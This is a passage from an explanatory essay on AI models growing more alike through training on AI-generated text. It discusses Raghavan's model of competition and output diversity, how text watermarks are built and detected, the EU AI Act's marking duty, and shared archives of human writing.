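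A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose that each model always repeats one answer to a given question, and that the two models never give the same answer. Two players who both use Llama 3.1 share a point 92% of the time, so each averages 0.46. If one of them switches to Phi-3.5, that player averages 0.68 and the other 0.92. Switching away from the shared model raises the player's score even though Phi-3.5 is less accurate, which is the opposite of the trap in hiring.

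Raghavan also proves that, in his model, stronger competition makes the players' output more diverse, but still less diverse than would be best for them as a group.

Whether being different helps also depends on the use. A company that writes advertisements loses if its slogans resemble a competitor's, but someone who asks for the dose of a medicine doesn't want an original answer. Raghavan studies customers who choose among existing models, so his results don't show that labs would build more distinctive ones. They do suggest that a lab could find an advantage its rivals overlook if its private evaluations measured the whole range of good answers. A benchmark that scores one answer per question would have ranked Llama 3.1 far above Phi-3.5 and would not have measured what made Phi-3.5 useful.

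### Measures that need several labs

Provenance marking would make it easier to leave the pool, because labs could recognise and remove AI text. Signed information attached to a file can record its origin, but is lost when someone copies the text into a web page. A watermark survives copying because it is in the wording itself. In a simple version, a secret key divides the vocabulary into two halves, and the program that runs the model chooses words from the first half slightly more often.

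Suppose that marked text takes 60% of its words from that half and human text takes 50%. A marked page of 1,000 words would then have about 600 words from that half, which practically never happens by chance in human text. A marked post of 200 words would have about 120, and about 0.3% of human posts of that length would have at least as many. If a user rewrites half of the long page, the count falls to about 550, which is still rare in human text. Marks should therefore work best on long, lightly edited pages.

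If marks let both labs in Case 2 cut the pool's share of their training from 20% to 5%, then after ten generations 60% of the gap would remain instead of 11%. But this requires most AI text to carry a mark that other labs can read. People who run open-weight models can switch marking off, and users can remove a mark by having an unmarked model rewrite the text. Labs would also have to give rivals a way to check for their marks without making the marks easy to forge. And a lab that wanted to copy a rival could use the marks to find the rival's text.

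Marking also creates an incentive problem, because the lab that marks its output risks losing customers to unmarked models, while the labs that filter their data get the benefit. A legal duty can help by applying to all labs. The EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable form, as far as technically feasible. The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026, and an amendment gave systems already on the market more time.

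The law makes an exception for systems that only assist with standard editing, so many pages that a model has polished will carry no mark. It is meant to help people recognise AI content and doesn't require labs to filter marked text out of their training data, so any effect on how similar models are would depend on what labs did with the marks.

A shared archive of human text would keep the consensus close to human writing, but like any public data, it would not preserve the differences between the labs. If both labs in Case 1 replaced the pool with an archive whose average is 50, the gap would stay at 80% of its original size.

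Labs could benefit more from an archive of human-written text by using different parts of it. If one lab took more from regional newspapers and another more from technical manuals, each would have human data that the other lacked. Common Crawl's snapshots from before ChatGPT are already a starting point for such an archive. Adding recent text would be harder because someone would have to verify that people wrote it.
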